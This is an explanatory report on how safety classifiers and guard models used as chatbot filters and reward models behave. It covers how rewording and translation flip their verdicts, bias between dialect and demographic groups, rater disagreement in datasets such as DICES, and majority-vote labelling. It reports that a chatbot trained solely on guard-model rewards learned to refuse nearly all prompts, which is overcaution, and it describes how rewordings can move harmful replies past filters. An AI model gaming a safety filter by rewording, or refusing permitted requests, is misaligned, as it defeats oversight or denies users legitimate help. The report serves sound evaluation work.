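# Instability and bias in safety classifiers used as filters and reward models

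## How safety classifiers are used, and how their verdicts can vary

A safety classifier is a model that scores or labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers in two ways. A classifier can filter text passing between the chatbot and its users, in which case its verdict determines whether the text gets through. A classifier can also help supply the reward during training, which is a number assigned to each of the chatbot's practice replies. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with higher rewards. A model that produces these numbers is called a reward model.

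A safety classifier can be accurate on average and still be unstable or biased. It is unstable if its verdict changes when nothing relevant to safety has changed, for example if it passes a harmless reply in one wording but not in another. It is biased if its errors or scores differ systematically between groups, such as speakers of two dialects. Ordinary variation in language can trigger either problem, even when nobody is attacking the classifier.

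### One reply at the filter

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous together, and the chatbot drafts the reply "Never mix bleach with ammonia; the fumes are toxic." Before the user sees the draft, it goes to a guard model, a safety classifier built from a language model. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, a language model with seven billion parameters that was trained further on conversations labelled by Meta's experts. It receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. Its answer must begin with "safe" or "unsafe".

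That one word comes with a number. Language models produce text in small units, or tokens, and at each step they compute a raw score (a logit) for every token that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual conversion into a probability: keep the logits of the two label tokens, ignore all the others, and rescale. With u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe",

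P(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)).

If the bleach reply gets logits of 1.0 for "unsafe" and 2.0 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 0.27. (All the figures for this reply are invented.) The filter then compares this score with a threshold, above which it blocks the text. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) uses 0.5, a common choice, which would let this reply through. If the chatbot had written "Bleach and ammonia make a toxic gas, so keep them apart", the logits might have been 1.5 and 1.0, giving a score of 0.62. The filter would then block the reply, and the user would see a refusal instead of the same advice.

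Some guard models also have a temperature setting. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) computes its score from the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether a text violates a stated policy, and it can first divide both by a constant, the temperature. A temperature of 2 would lower a score of 0.62 to 0.56. The reply would still be blocked at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.6 it would now pass. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings used to compute the score.

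Papers also differ in what a high score means. In *ShieldGemma* and in Ball and Haupt's work, a high score means harmful. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) score safety, so 0.98 means very safe. Readers comparing scores across papers have to check which direction each paper uses.

Two rates describe how a filter performs at a given threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks, and recall is the share of harmful texts that it blocks. If a filter blocks 30 of 1,000 harmless replies and 90 of 100 harmful ones, its false-positive rate is 3% and its recall is 90%. A stricter threshold might raise recall to 97% but also raise the false-positive rate to 8%. Only measures of ranking, such as AUROC (the chance that a random harmful text scores as more harmful than a random harmless one), don't depend on the threshold.

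The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Their guard model has a third label, "controversial", for texts on which policies reasonably differ. A strict mode counts these as unsafe and a loose mode counts them as safe, which amounts to moving the threshold. The team measured F1, a single figure that combines recall with precision, the share of blocked texts that really are harmful. On the Aegis set of test prompts, their largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set the order reversed, with 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The team attributed the reversal to different safety policies behind the two sets of labels, so some of what a benchmark counts as error is disagreement over which texts should be considered unsafe.

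Companies sometimes deliberately set classifiers to err on the side of blocking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a safety margin that also blocks content that is very likely benign. Blocked requests go to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. A false positive in such a system gives the user a weaker answer or an interruption. This is milder than a flat refusal but still a drawback, and some groups of users may experience it more often than others.

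### The same reply in training

A reward model learns from comparisons. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Say that they preferred the bleach warning to a bare "I can't help with that." The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard construction: a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts two such numbers into the probability that a judge prefers the chosen reply to the rejected one:

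P(chosen over rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))).

If the warning scores 2.0 and the refusal 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Fitting adjusts the model to make the recorded human preferences as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs. For this pair, the negative logarithm, or loss, is 0.20. If the model had swapped the two scores, the probability would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and the correction would have been larger.

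Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same result. A single reward therefore has no fixed meaning or natural threshold, and can only be interpreted by comparison with another. A reward model can be tested by scoring two versions of one reply that differ only in wording or dialect, and checking whether the difference is near zero.

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several replies to each prompt, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely in future. A guard model can supply the reward directly. An appendix to *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a setup in which the safety reward is the probability of "safe" from the token conversion above. The first wording of the bleach advice would get a reward of 0.73 and the second 0.38, so training would push the chatbot towards the first wording, although the two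 are equally safe. An odd verdict at the filter affects a single reply, but in training it can change how the chatbot habitually replies.

The Qwen Team trained a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, using only their guard model's verdicts as the reward, and it learned to refuse almost every test prompt. The reward was 1 when the guard model labelled both the chatbot's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Refusing was the easiest way to get a high score, and in the mode without extended reasoning the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of the test prompts were harmful (2,000, against 210 benign ones), so many of these refusals may have been appropriate. A second version, trained on a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, refused only 5.3% of the time. WildGuard, a separate guard model, rated 98.1% of the second version's replies safe, against 100% for the first.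 A stricter judge, a large Qwen model, rated 86.5% of the second version's replies safe, against 99.7% for the first, so the refusals did make the replies somewhat safer.

Ball and Haupt raise a subtler worry about using one classifier as both filter and reward model. They argue that a chatbot trained only to avoid being blocked has no incentive to score any lower than just under the threshold, where small errors in the score can change the verdict. They propose adding the distance between the score and 0.5 to the reward. Clearly safe replies then get a higher reward, as do clearly unsafe ones, which the filter will catch. For a chatbot with seven billion parameters, the share of replies to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to defeat a chatbot's safeguards) that scored outside the band from 0.1 to 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%. Their main comparison is with chatbots that had no such training,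 so it is better evidence that the added reward works than that training only to avoid blocking leaves scores near the threshold. Even a score far from the threshold doesn't guarantee a stable verdict if a rewording can move it from one end of the scale to the other.

### Telling instability from bias

Deciding whether a change is relevant to safety takes judgement. Pinneri and Louizos present two refusals as equivalent, but a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5. Neither reply contains anything harmful, so a classifier whose task is to judge the reply should pass both, though one could object that the second adds that the conversation was unsafe.

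The flip rate measures instability as the share of original-rewrite pairs on which the verdict changes. Pinneri and Louizos instead make several rewrites of each original and record the share of originals for which at least one rewrite changes the verdict. This report calls that share the set flip rate to distinguish it from the flip rate. The set flip rate grows with the number of rewrites. If every rewrite had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, the flip rate would be 5%, but with ten rewrites per original the set flip rate would be about 40%.

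A test for bias compares a classifier's verdicts between groups. The table gives made-up results for two classifiers and two groups of speakers. Each row covers 100 harmless texts and one rewording of each.

| Classifier | Group | Blocked as written | Blocked when reworded | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| A | 2 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

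Classifier A is unstable but unbiased. Its false-positive rate is 10% for both groups, before and after rewording, yet only two of the ten texts it blocks at first stay blocked, and it blocks eight others instead. An audit that checked only error rates would miss this instability. Classifier B gives every text the same verdict after rewording but blocks group 2 four times as often as group 1, a bias that would not show up in a test of rewording alone.

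Comparing false positive rates between real groups is difficult because the groups may write about different topics, which could explain a gap. A paired audit avoids this problem by scoring two versions of the same text that differ only in wording, language or dialect. When the versions differ in dialect, the direction of the verdict changes matters as much as their number. If the verdict changes in 12 of 100 pairs, six in each direction, the classifier is unstable but neither dialect is affected more. If 11 of those 12 verdicts change from pass to block when the text is put into one particular dialect, the classifier is biased against that dialect.

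A related property is calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. When a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, an average of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Classifiers in use in 2026

The oldest type still in use is the dedicated classifier, which developers train for a fixed list of harms. Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation API are examples. A dedicated classifier typically gives a probability for each category, and the highest can serve as the overall score. Changing the policy usually requires new labels and retraining. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers from written rules. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), later versions work in stages and combine separate classifiers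 with measurements from inside the chatbot.

Guard models are more flexible because they receive the policy as part of their input, but their training labels still influence their verdicts. For *ShieldGemma*, Google had three raters judge each example and kept the majority verdict. The Qwen Team used more than 1.19 million examples, some of them synthetic, and had several Qwen models vote on the ones without labels. In both cases, voting removes most of the disagreement among the judges before the guard model is trained.

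Another type of classifier reasons from a written policy each time it labels a text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announces the release of two such models, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters, which anyone can download. A developer supplies the policy, and the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it labels the text. OpenAI has an internal counterpart, Safety Reasoner, which lets it revise a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for products that teenagers use, described in its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

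OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) shows the models' limits. On an internal test with several policies at once, the larger model was right on 46.3% of texts, the smaller on 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. The measure is strict, because a text counts only if the verdict is right under every policy. (A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would score 48%.) OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the reasoning takes so much time and computing power that it is hard to run on all content. For Safety Reasoner, it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to examine. The written reasoning can also contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied, so it is weak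 evidence of why the model reached its verdict. The published test in 14 languages measured the models as chatbots, on general knowledge questions, so it gives no direct evidence on whether their safety verdicts are consistent across languages.

Linear probes are the type of safety classifier that needs the least extra computing, because they reuse numbers the chatbot has already computed. While a chatbot processes a text, it computes an internal state for every token, which is a long list of numbers. A linear probe averages these lists over the text, multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), such probes detected risky behaviour by AI agents more reliably than the outputs of guard models did.

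Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes used at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes they had trained on short texts failed on long ones, even though a longer text can make the same request. They designed new probes that handled long texts better but were no longer purely linear, and this work informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. They also built a cascade with two thresholds. A text that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and a language model decides the cases in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. A change of wording that moves the probe's score across either threshold also changes which model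 gives the verdict.

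## Raters who disagree about the same chatbot reply

Google and the Qwen Team used votes to settle disagreements among the judges who labelled training data for their guard models. Each text ends up with a single label that doesn't show how close the vote was. Researchers need many ratings of the same reply to find out whether other judges would have voted the same way, but most labelling projects collect only three to five.

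The DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took these from a collection of about 8,000. Each conversation had at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply. Some of these replies are mild. In one conversation, reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people's answers, the chatbot ends by telling the user that they don't have to talk to it.

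The dataset has two parts.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the US and India | 123, all in the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123 (104 after exclusions) |
| Each rater judged | some of the conversations | all of the conversations |
| Balanced by | country and gender | gender, age and race or ethnicity |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
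| Expert safety label | no | yes |

The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations such as promoting brands. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the overall rating was "unsafe". In DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

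Agreement was low among the DICES-350 raters, who all saw the same text. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For each conversation, one trust and safety expert also chose a label and five others checked it. This label differed from the raters' majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority voted "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true.

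### Differences between groups

In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 raters found this reply unsafe, 35 found it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% found it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

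They chose this example to illustrate a difference, so it can't show how common such differences are. For that, Homan and colleagues analysed both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 ratings. Each rater had judged hundreds of conversations, and an analysis that treated all the ratings as independent could mistake a few strict individuals for a strict group. They therefore used a multilevel model, which gives every rater and every conversation a term of its own. In simplified form, the score for rater i and conversation j is

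score = α + r_i + c_j + β₁X₁ + … + β_kX_k.

A higher score makes an "unsafe" rating more likely. The term r_i is the rater's personal strictness, and c_j is how unsafe the conversation seems to raters in general. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a given group and 0 otherwise, and its β is the effect of belonging to that group. Some versions add terms for combinations of groups, so that the difference between women and men can vary by race. The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect and a probability that the effect is positive or negative.

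Age had the clearest effect, with younger raters more likely to choose "unsafe". East Asian women were less likely than White raters to choose "unsafe" and South Asian women were more likely to, although the evidence that being both South Asian and a woman had an additional effect was weaker. Homan and colleagues stress that race had no clear effect on its own once the model included combinations of traits. But in their simpler model without combinations, South Asian raters were clearly stricter than White raters, and East Asian raters were clearly more lenient.

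The seriousness of a conversation affected some groups' ratings more than others'. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for those they considered extreme. For White raters, it rose by only 11 percentage points. The estimates for Indigenous raters are uncertain because there were only ten of them, from very different peoples.

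Raters varied a great deal within every demographic group. The estimated spread in their strictness was about as wide in the models that included race, gender, age and education as in the one that left them out. Xu and colleagues likewise found that demographic characteristics only weakly predicted the DICES ratings. Recruiting a balanced pool of raters prevents some systematic errors, but a small panel's verdict still depends heavily on which individuals are on it.

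### How repeatable a vote of three is

Suppose that 40% of people would find a reply unsafe, and that three people picked at random vote on it. If p is the share who would find it unsafe, the chance that the majority votes "unsafe" is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The first term covers the three ways exactly two raters can choose "unsafe", and the second covers a unanimous vote. With p = 0.4, the probability of an "unsafe" majority is 0.288 + 0.064, or about 35%. If a second team labels the same reply with three new raters, the probability that the two teams' majority labels differ is 2 × 0.352 × 0.648, or about 46%. The next table shows the same calculation for other panel sizes.

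| Raters per panel | Majority votes "unsafe" | Two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% |
| 3 | 35% | 46% |
| 5 | 32% | 43% |
| 101 | 2% | 4% |

For this reply, a vote of three is barely more repeatable than one person's opinion. For a reply that only 10% of people find unsafe, two panels of three would disagree 5% of the time. Small panels are therefore adequate for clear cases, but their verdicts on contested ones are close to random. The verdict also depends on which pool the raters come from. If the percentages for the lynching reply held in general, a panel of three Black raters would label it unsafe 78% of the time, and a panel of three White raters 30%.

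Panels of three raters are normal. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 34,248 samples that Nvidia built to train guard models. Twelve annotators in the United States labelled it, with at least three annotations per item and a majority vote on whether the item was safe. Agreement between annotators was about 74%.

If that figure is the share of annotator pairs who agreed on safe or unsafe, it could reflect very different amounts of instability. Annotators might split about 85 to 15 on every item, in which case a second vote by three annotators would change about 12% of the labels. Or they might split 60 to 40 on just over half of the items and agree unanimously on the rest, in which case a second vote would change about 25%. Telling these cases apart requires more than the average, such as the individual annotations.

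Annotators could also label borderline items "Needs Caution", which a developer can treat as either safe or unsafe. This keeps some of the uncertainty visible, like the "controversial" label in Qwen3Guard.

Annotators for Aegis 2.0 also labelled whole conversations, so a conversation could count as unsafe because of the user's request even if the chatbot had refused it. More annotators would not have solved this problem. Where the vote was "unsafe", Ghosh and colleagues had three language models judge the reply separately and took the majority verdict. When a guard model was trained without these separate labels, its F1 score for judging replies fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on one test set and from 0.789 to 0.521 on another.

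### Why raters disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three sources of disagreement, each with its own remedy:

- Mistakes in the task occur when annotators misunderstand or misapply the instructions, for example by judging the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. The remedy is better training and quality control.
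- An ambiguous policy leaves a case open. A ban on "offensive language" may not specify whether quoting such language in a lesson is allowed. The remedy is a clearer policy.
- Differing values remain even when everyone understands the task and the policy in the same way. No instruction can remove this disagreement, and someone has to decide how much weight each view should get.

Disagreement caused by ambiguity is hard to separate from disagreement over values, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. A majority vote treats all three sources of disagreement alike.

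Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's working rules from the labels alone, using what they call annotator policy models. They first build a vocabulary of concepts by having GPT-4o list the safety-related words and phrases in BeaverTails, a large safety dataset. Merging near-duplicates and grouping related items leaves 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".

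Next, a program marks which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average, by converting texts and concepts into lists of numbers and measuring how similar they are. A mark for weapons, for instance, means only that the text mentions one, whether or not the mention is harmful. Every annotator's model uses the same marks, so differences between the models should come from how annotators weigh the concepts.

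They then fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version is a logistic regression,

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁c₁ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃))),

where c is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and no weight w can be negative. A text with no relevant concepts then counts as safe, and each concept can only make it less safe. To take invented numbers, let b be −3, the weight for "weapon" 2 and the weight for "instructions" 2.5. A text that only mentions a weapon gets a probability of 0.27, and one that also gives instructions gets 0.82. The other version learns a list of rules, such as "weapon and instructions", and labels a text unsafe if any rule applies. To compare two annotators, the researchers look for concepts or rules that appear in one model and not in the other.

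Five language models acted as annotators in tests of the method, and pairs of them disagreed on 10–20% of the BeaverTails texts. Accuracy is above 80% according to the abstract, but in the detailed results it ranges from 71% to 83%, depending on the annotator, the dataset and the version of the method. On BeaverTails, the rule-based version caught between 47% and 78% of the texts that an annotator had called unsafe, so the rules can miss much of what an annotator objects to.

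In another test, the researchers created two artificial annotators by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one case and drugs as safe in the other. The fitted models recovered this difference. The researchers also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a policy model had relied on, though some edits only added a disclaimer. In most cases, the annotator's new verdict matched the policy model's new prediction. This is a lenient test, because many annotators would call a text safe once the dangerous items were removed, whatever their rules were.

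For DICES-350, Oesterling and colleagues added concepts that describe what the user and the chatbot do, such as "model: changing the subject". They fitted rules to each rater's labels and compared these with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had mistakenly called replies unsafe because the user behaved badly, the same confusion that Ghosh and colleagues had to correct for. Others objected when the chatbot deflected a harmful remark without challenging it or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled the examples of both behaviours as safe, but the policy did not clearly settle either case.

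These patterns explain only part of the disagreement, because they all concern raters who were stricter than the experts, and the raters' majority was usually more lenient. The analysis also covers 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, which may make mistakes look more common than they were among careful raters.

The researchers also fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this change of subject unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated raters labelled unsafe and raters with a high school education or less labelled safe. With only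 350 conversations, such rules can rest on very few examples. The method also shows what people disagree about but not why, so a difference between groups might reflect different readings of the policy instead of different values.

### Majority votes on hate speech

Voting could do further damage if a classifier learns to be certain about texts that divided people. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested this with HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of posts in the training data. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". A filter that blocks both categories would not need to settle these disputes, so the disagreement rate overstates the problem for such a filter.

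The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first was trained on the majority label. The second was trained on the share of votes for each label, so a two-to-one split became 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make its prediction.

| Training labels | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hate/offensive disputes |
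|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Shares of the vote | 80% | 58% | 0.65 |
| Separate annotators | 83% | 55% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't recover the information lost in the majority vote, and that developers should collect labels differently. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. In every row, the majority label counts as correct, but three other crowdworkers might have chosen a different label for a disputed post. No classifier could predict such labels reliably, and one that correctly predicted a split in opinion would get no credit. The confidence figures are more informative. The model trained on majority votes assigned much higher confidence to its wrong answers, although averaging 106 outputs would lower confidence in any case.

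The researchers also checked whether careless reading explained the disagreements. The crowdworkers had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed over "hate speech" and "offensive", the highlighted words overlapped by more than half, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that many of them noticed the same content but drew the line between the labels in different places. It does not show whether culture or personal habit explains where they drew it. The researchers acknowledge that extending the result to guard models and reward models is still a hypothesis.

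### One label or many

A developer can respond to this disagreement by keeping a single label for each text, set by experts or a written policy. The best argument for this is that a filter has to pass or block each text, so somebody must decide. A written policy makes the decisions consistent, and people can criticise and revise it. Experts can also avoid mistakes that ordinary raters make. DICES-350 offers some support for this view, because in 30% of its conversations most raters passed a reply that the experts considered unsafe. The scoring rule doesn't explain this leniency, since one "yes" was enough for an "unsafe" rating. The experts may have recognised dangers that the raters missed.

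They may also have been stricter. The experts worked for the company that built the dataset and wrote the guidelines for its raters, so agreement with their labels is partly agreement with the company's standards. A single label records a contested judgement in the same way as an obvious one, so a classifier trained on such labels cannot learn that 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters objected to the lynching reply.

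The alternative is to keep the individual ratings and model raters or groups separately. A developer can then see which texts are contested and by whom, and choose whose judgement should count for a particular product. In jury learning, which Muhumuza and colleagues suggest testing next, the developer sets each group's weight explicitly. A majority vote also weights groups, by how many of their members happen to be in the pool, without anyone having to justify those weights.

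Rating all of Aegis 2.0 as densely as DICES-350, which has 104 ratings per item, would take about 3.6 million ratings instead of the 86,736 that Nvidia collected. At two minutes per rating, the median in DICES-350, this would take about 119,000 hours. Developers also need personal information about raters, and groups with few raters give unreliable estimates.

Modelling groups of raters does not always improve predictions. Xu and colleagues built a model that sends each text through different sub-networks depending on the rater's demographic characteristics. It outperformed every model it was compared with, for every group, on a dataset of about 108,000 comments rated for toxicity. A fine-tuned Llama model did better on the DICES dataset, where these characteristics predicted little.

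Separate models also leave open how to make the final decision. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that a text counts as unsafe if any group's rules apply. Because each rule can only make a text less safe, adding rules either leaves the filter unchanged or makes it block more. People who find the additional blocked texts harmless would lose access to them.

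A developer can combine the strongest parts of the two approaches by correcting mistakes in the task, clarifying the policy where raters read it differently, and keeping the individual ratings even when a policy decides the final label. Even three ratings per text, which Nvidia already had, contain more information than the majority label alone. Labels also depend on what raters know about a text. For instance, raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that it was probably in African American English.

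The choice of labels changes what "accuracy" means. With expert labels, accuracy measures agreement with the experts, so a classifier that matched the majority of raters on every DICES-350 conversation would be only 66% accurate. If the label is the majority vote of three raters, accuracy also depends on who voted. When 40% of people find a reply unsafe, a classifier that labels it safe will match the vote 65% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible for that reply.

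With individual ratings, accuracy measures how well the classifier predicts what particular people think. If 60% of people rate a reply safe, "safe" is the right prediction for those people, and a predicted probability of 0.4 for "unsafe" is correct for the whole population. A filter must still either block the reply or allow it, and the accuracy of its decisions can differ between groups. If it blocked the lynching reply, it would agree with 70% of the Black raters in DICES-350 and 36% of the White raters.

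## Guard models tested with reworded and translated text

Raters' disagreements can make a guard model's verdicts contestable, but the model could still judge consistently. Two experiments tested this by rewording or translating part of what guard models read, with seemingly conflicting results. Pinneri and Louizos reworded chatbot replies. For Llama Guard 3 8B, they report that on average 44.5% of replies had at least one rewording that changed the verdict. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) reworded users' requests to AI agents. On average, the share of a general-purpose model's verdicts that changed was at most 1.4 percentage points higher for English rewordings than for a stray space. Translations often changed more verdicts.

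### Reworded replies

Pinneri and Louizos tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma, each in two sizes between one and nine billion parameters. They used another small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Qwen then reworded each reply several times, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone. It also judged whether each rewording meant the same as the original, and the researchers discarded those it judged different. The guard models scored the originals and the remaining rewordings for safety, and a score below 0.5 counted as unsafe.

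The researchers sorted the original replies into three bins by score: confidently unsafe (0.25 or less), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75), and confidently safe (0.75 or more). The table shows the set flip rate (the share of originals with at least one changed verdict) in each bin.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe | Average of the bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 44.5% |
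| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 50.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 27.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 28.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 29.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 35.0% |

Changes in the ambiguous bin are unsurprising, because a small shift can move a score of 0.45 across the threshold. Changes in the confidently unsafe bin are more worrying. Llama Guard 3 8B labeled at least one rewording safe for half of the replies it placed there. That rewording would have passed the filter if the reply was harmful, or corrected a mistake if the reply was harmless. The set flip rate can't distinguish these cases, because it compares a model's verdicts with each other and not with human labels.

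Pinneri and Louizos also paired different prompts with two sets of replies that people had written and checked, one of refusals and one of expressions of agreement. Llama Guard 3 8B gave the refusal "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average safety score of 0.96, but for at least one prompt it scored this reply 0.98 lower than a standard refusal. Large drops must have been rare for the average to be that high, but a user who sent a prompt that caused one would have seen a harmless refusal blocked.

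### What the average of 44.5% measures

The figure for Llama Guard 3 8B is the plain average of its three bins:

(50.00 + 83.33 + 0.25) / 3 = 44.53.

Each bin counts equally, however many replies it contains, and Pinneri and Louizos do not give those numbers. Suppose that 2% of replies were confidently unsafe, 3% were ambiguous and 95% were confidently safe. The share of all replies with at least one changed verdict would then be

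0.02 × 50.00 + 0.03 × 83.33 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 3.7%.

These shares are invented, but there is some evidence in an appendix that few replies scored as unsafe. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the set flip rate was 59.09% when the original reply scored below the 0.5 threshold and 0.54% when it scored at or above it. Thirteen flips among 22 replies below the threshold would give 59.09%, but larger counts could too.

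Much of the contrast between the bins could also arise because they hold unequal numbers of replies. If a model scored 980 replies as safe and 20 as unsafe, and ten in each group had a rewording on the other side of the threshold, the set flip rates would be 1% and 50%. The average of the bins can fall without any verdict changing. Softening ShieldGemma 9B's confidence reduced its average from 29.8% to 1.1% only because replies moved between bins.

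The size of the sets matters too. If each of n rewordings has an independent chance f of changing the verdict, the set flip rate is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If each of 15 rewordings, about the number in the handwritten sets, has a 2% chance of flipping the verdict, the set flip rate is 26%. A 4.5% chance per rewording is enough to raise it to 50%. These calculations assume that rewordings of the same reply are independent, which is unlikely, so the real rate probably rises more slowly with set size. Even so, two set flip rates are comparable only if the sets are about the same size.

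By the same formula, if 2% of the accepted rewordings had changed the meaning, about 26% of sets of 15 would contain at least one faulty rewording, and a guard model could be right to change its verdict on it. Pinneri and Louizos checked Qwen's judgement on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the 301 pairs Qwen called equivalent, only 193 (64%) had a human rating of at least four out of five. The researchers also cite a precision above 90%, but Qwen reached this only on its most confident answers, which missed over 93% of the equivalent pairs.

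The 64% probably understates the quality of the rewordings, since most of the benchmark pairs differed in meaning and most rewordings presumably didn't. Qwen wrongly accepted about 10% of the pairs that differed. If 90% of its rewordings kept the original meaning and it judged them as accurately as the benchmark pairs, about 98% of those it accepted would have kept the meaning. Subtle changes are harder to catch, though, and some appear in the published examples. One rewording turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would still let some people in. Llama Guard 3 8B gave the original a safety score of 0.21 and the rewording 0.90.

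Human labels make a test of this kind easier to interpret. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 chatbot replies, half of which a majority of three annotators had labelled harmful. They had a language model rewrite each reply as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the old ones in at least 99% of cases.

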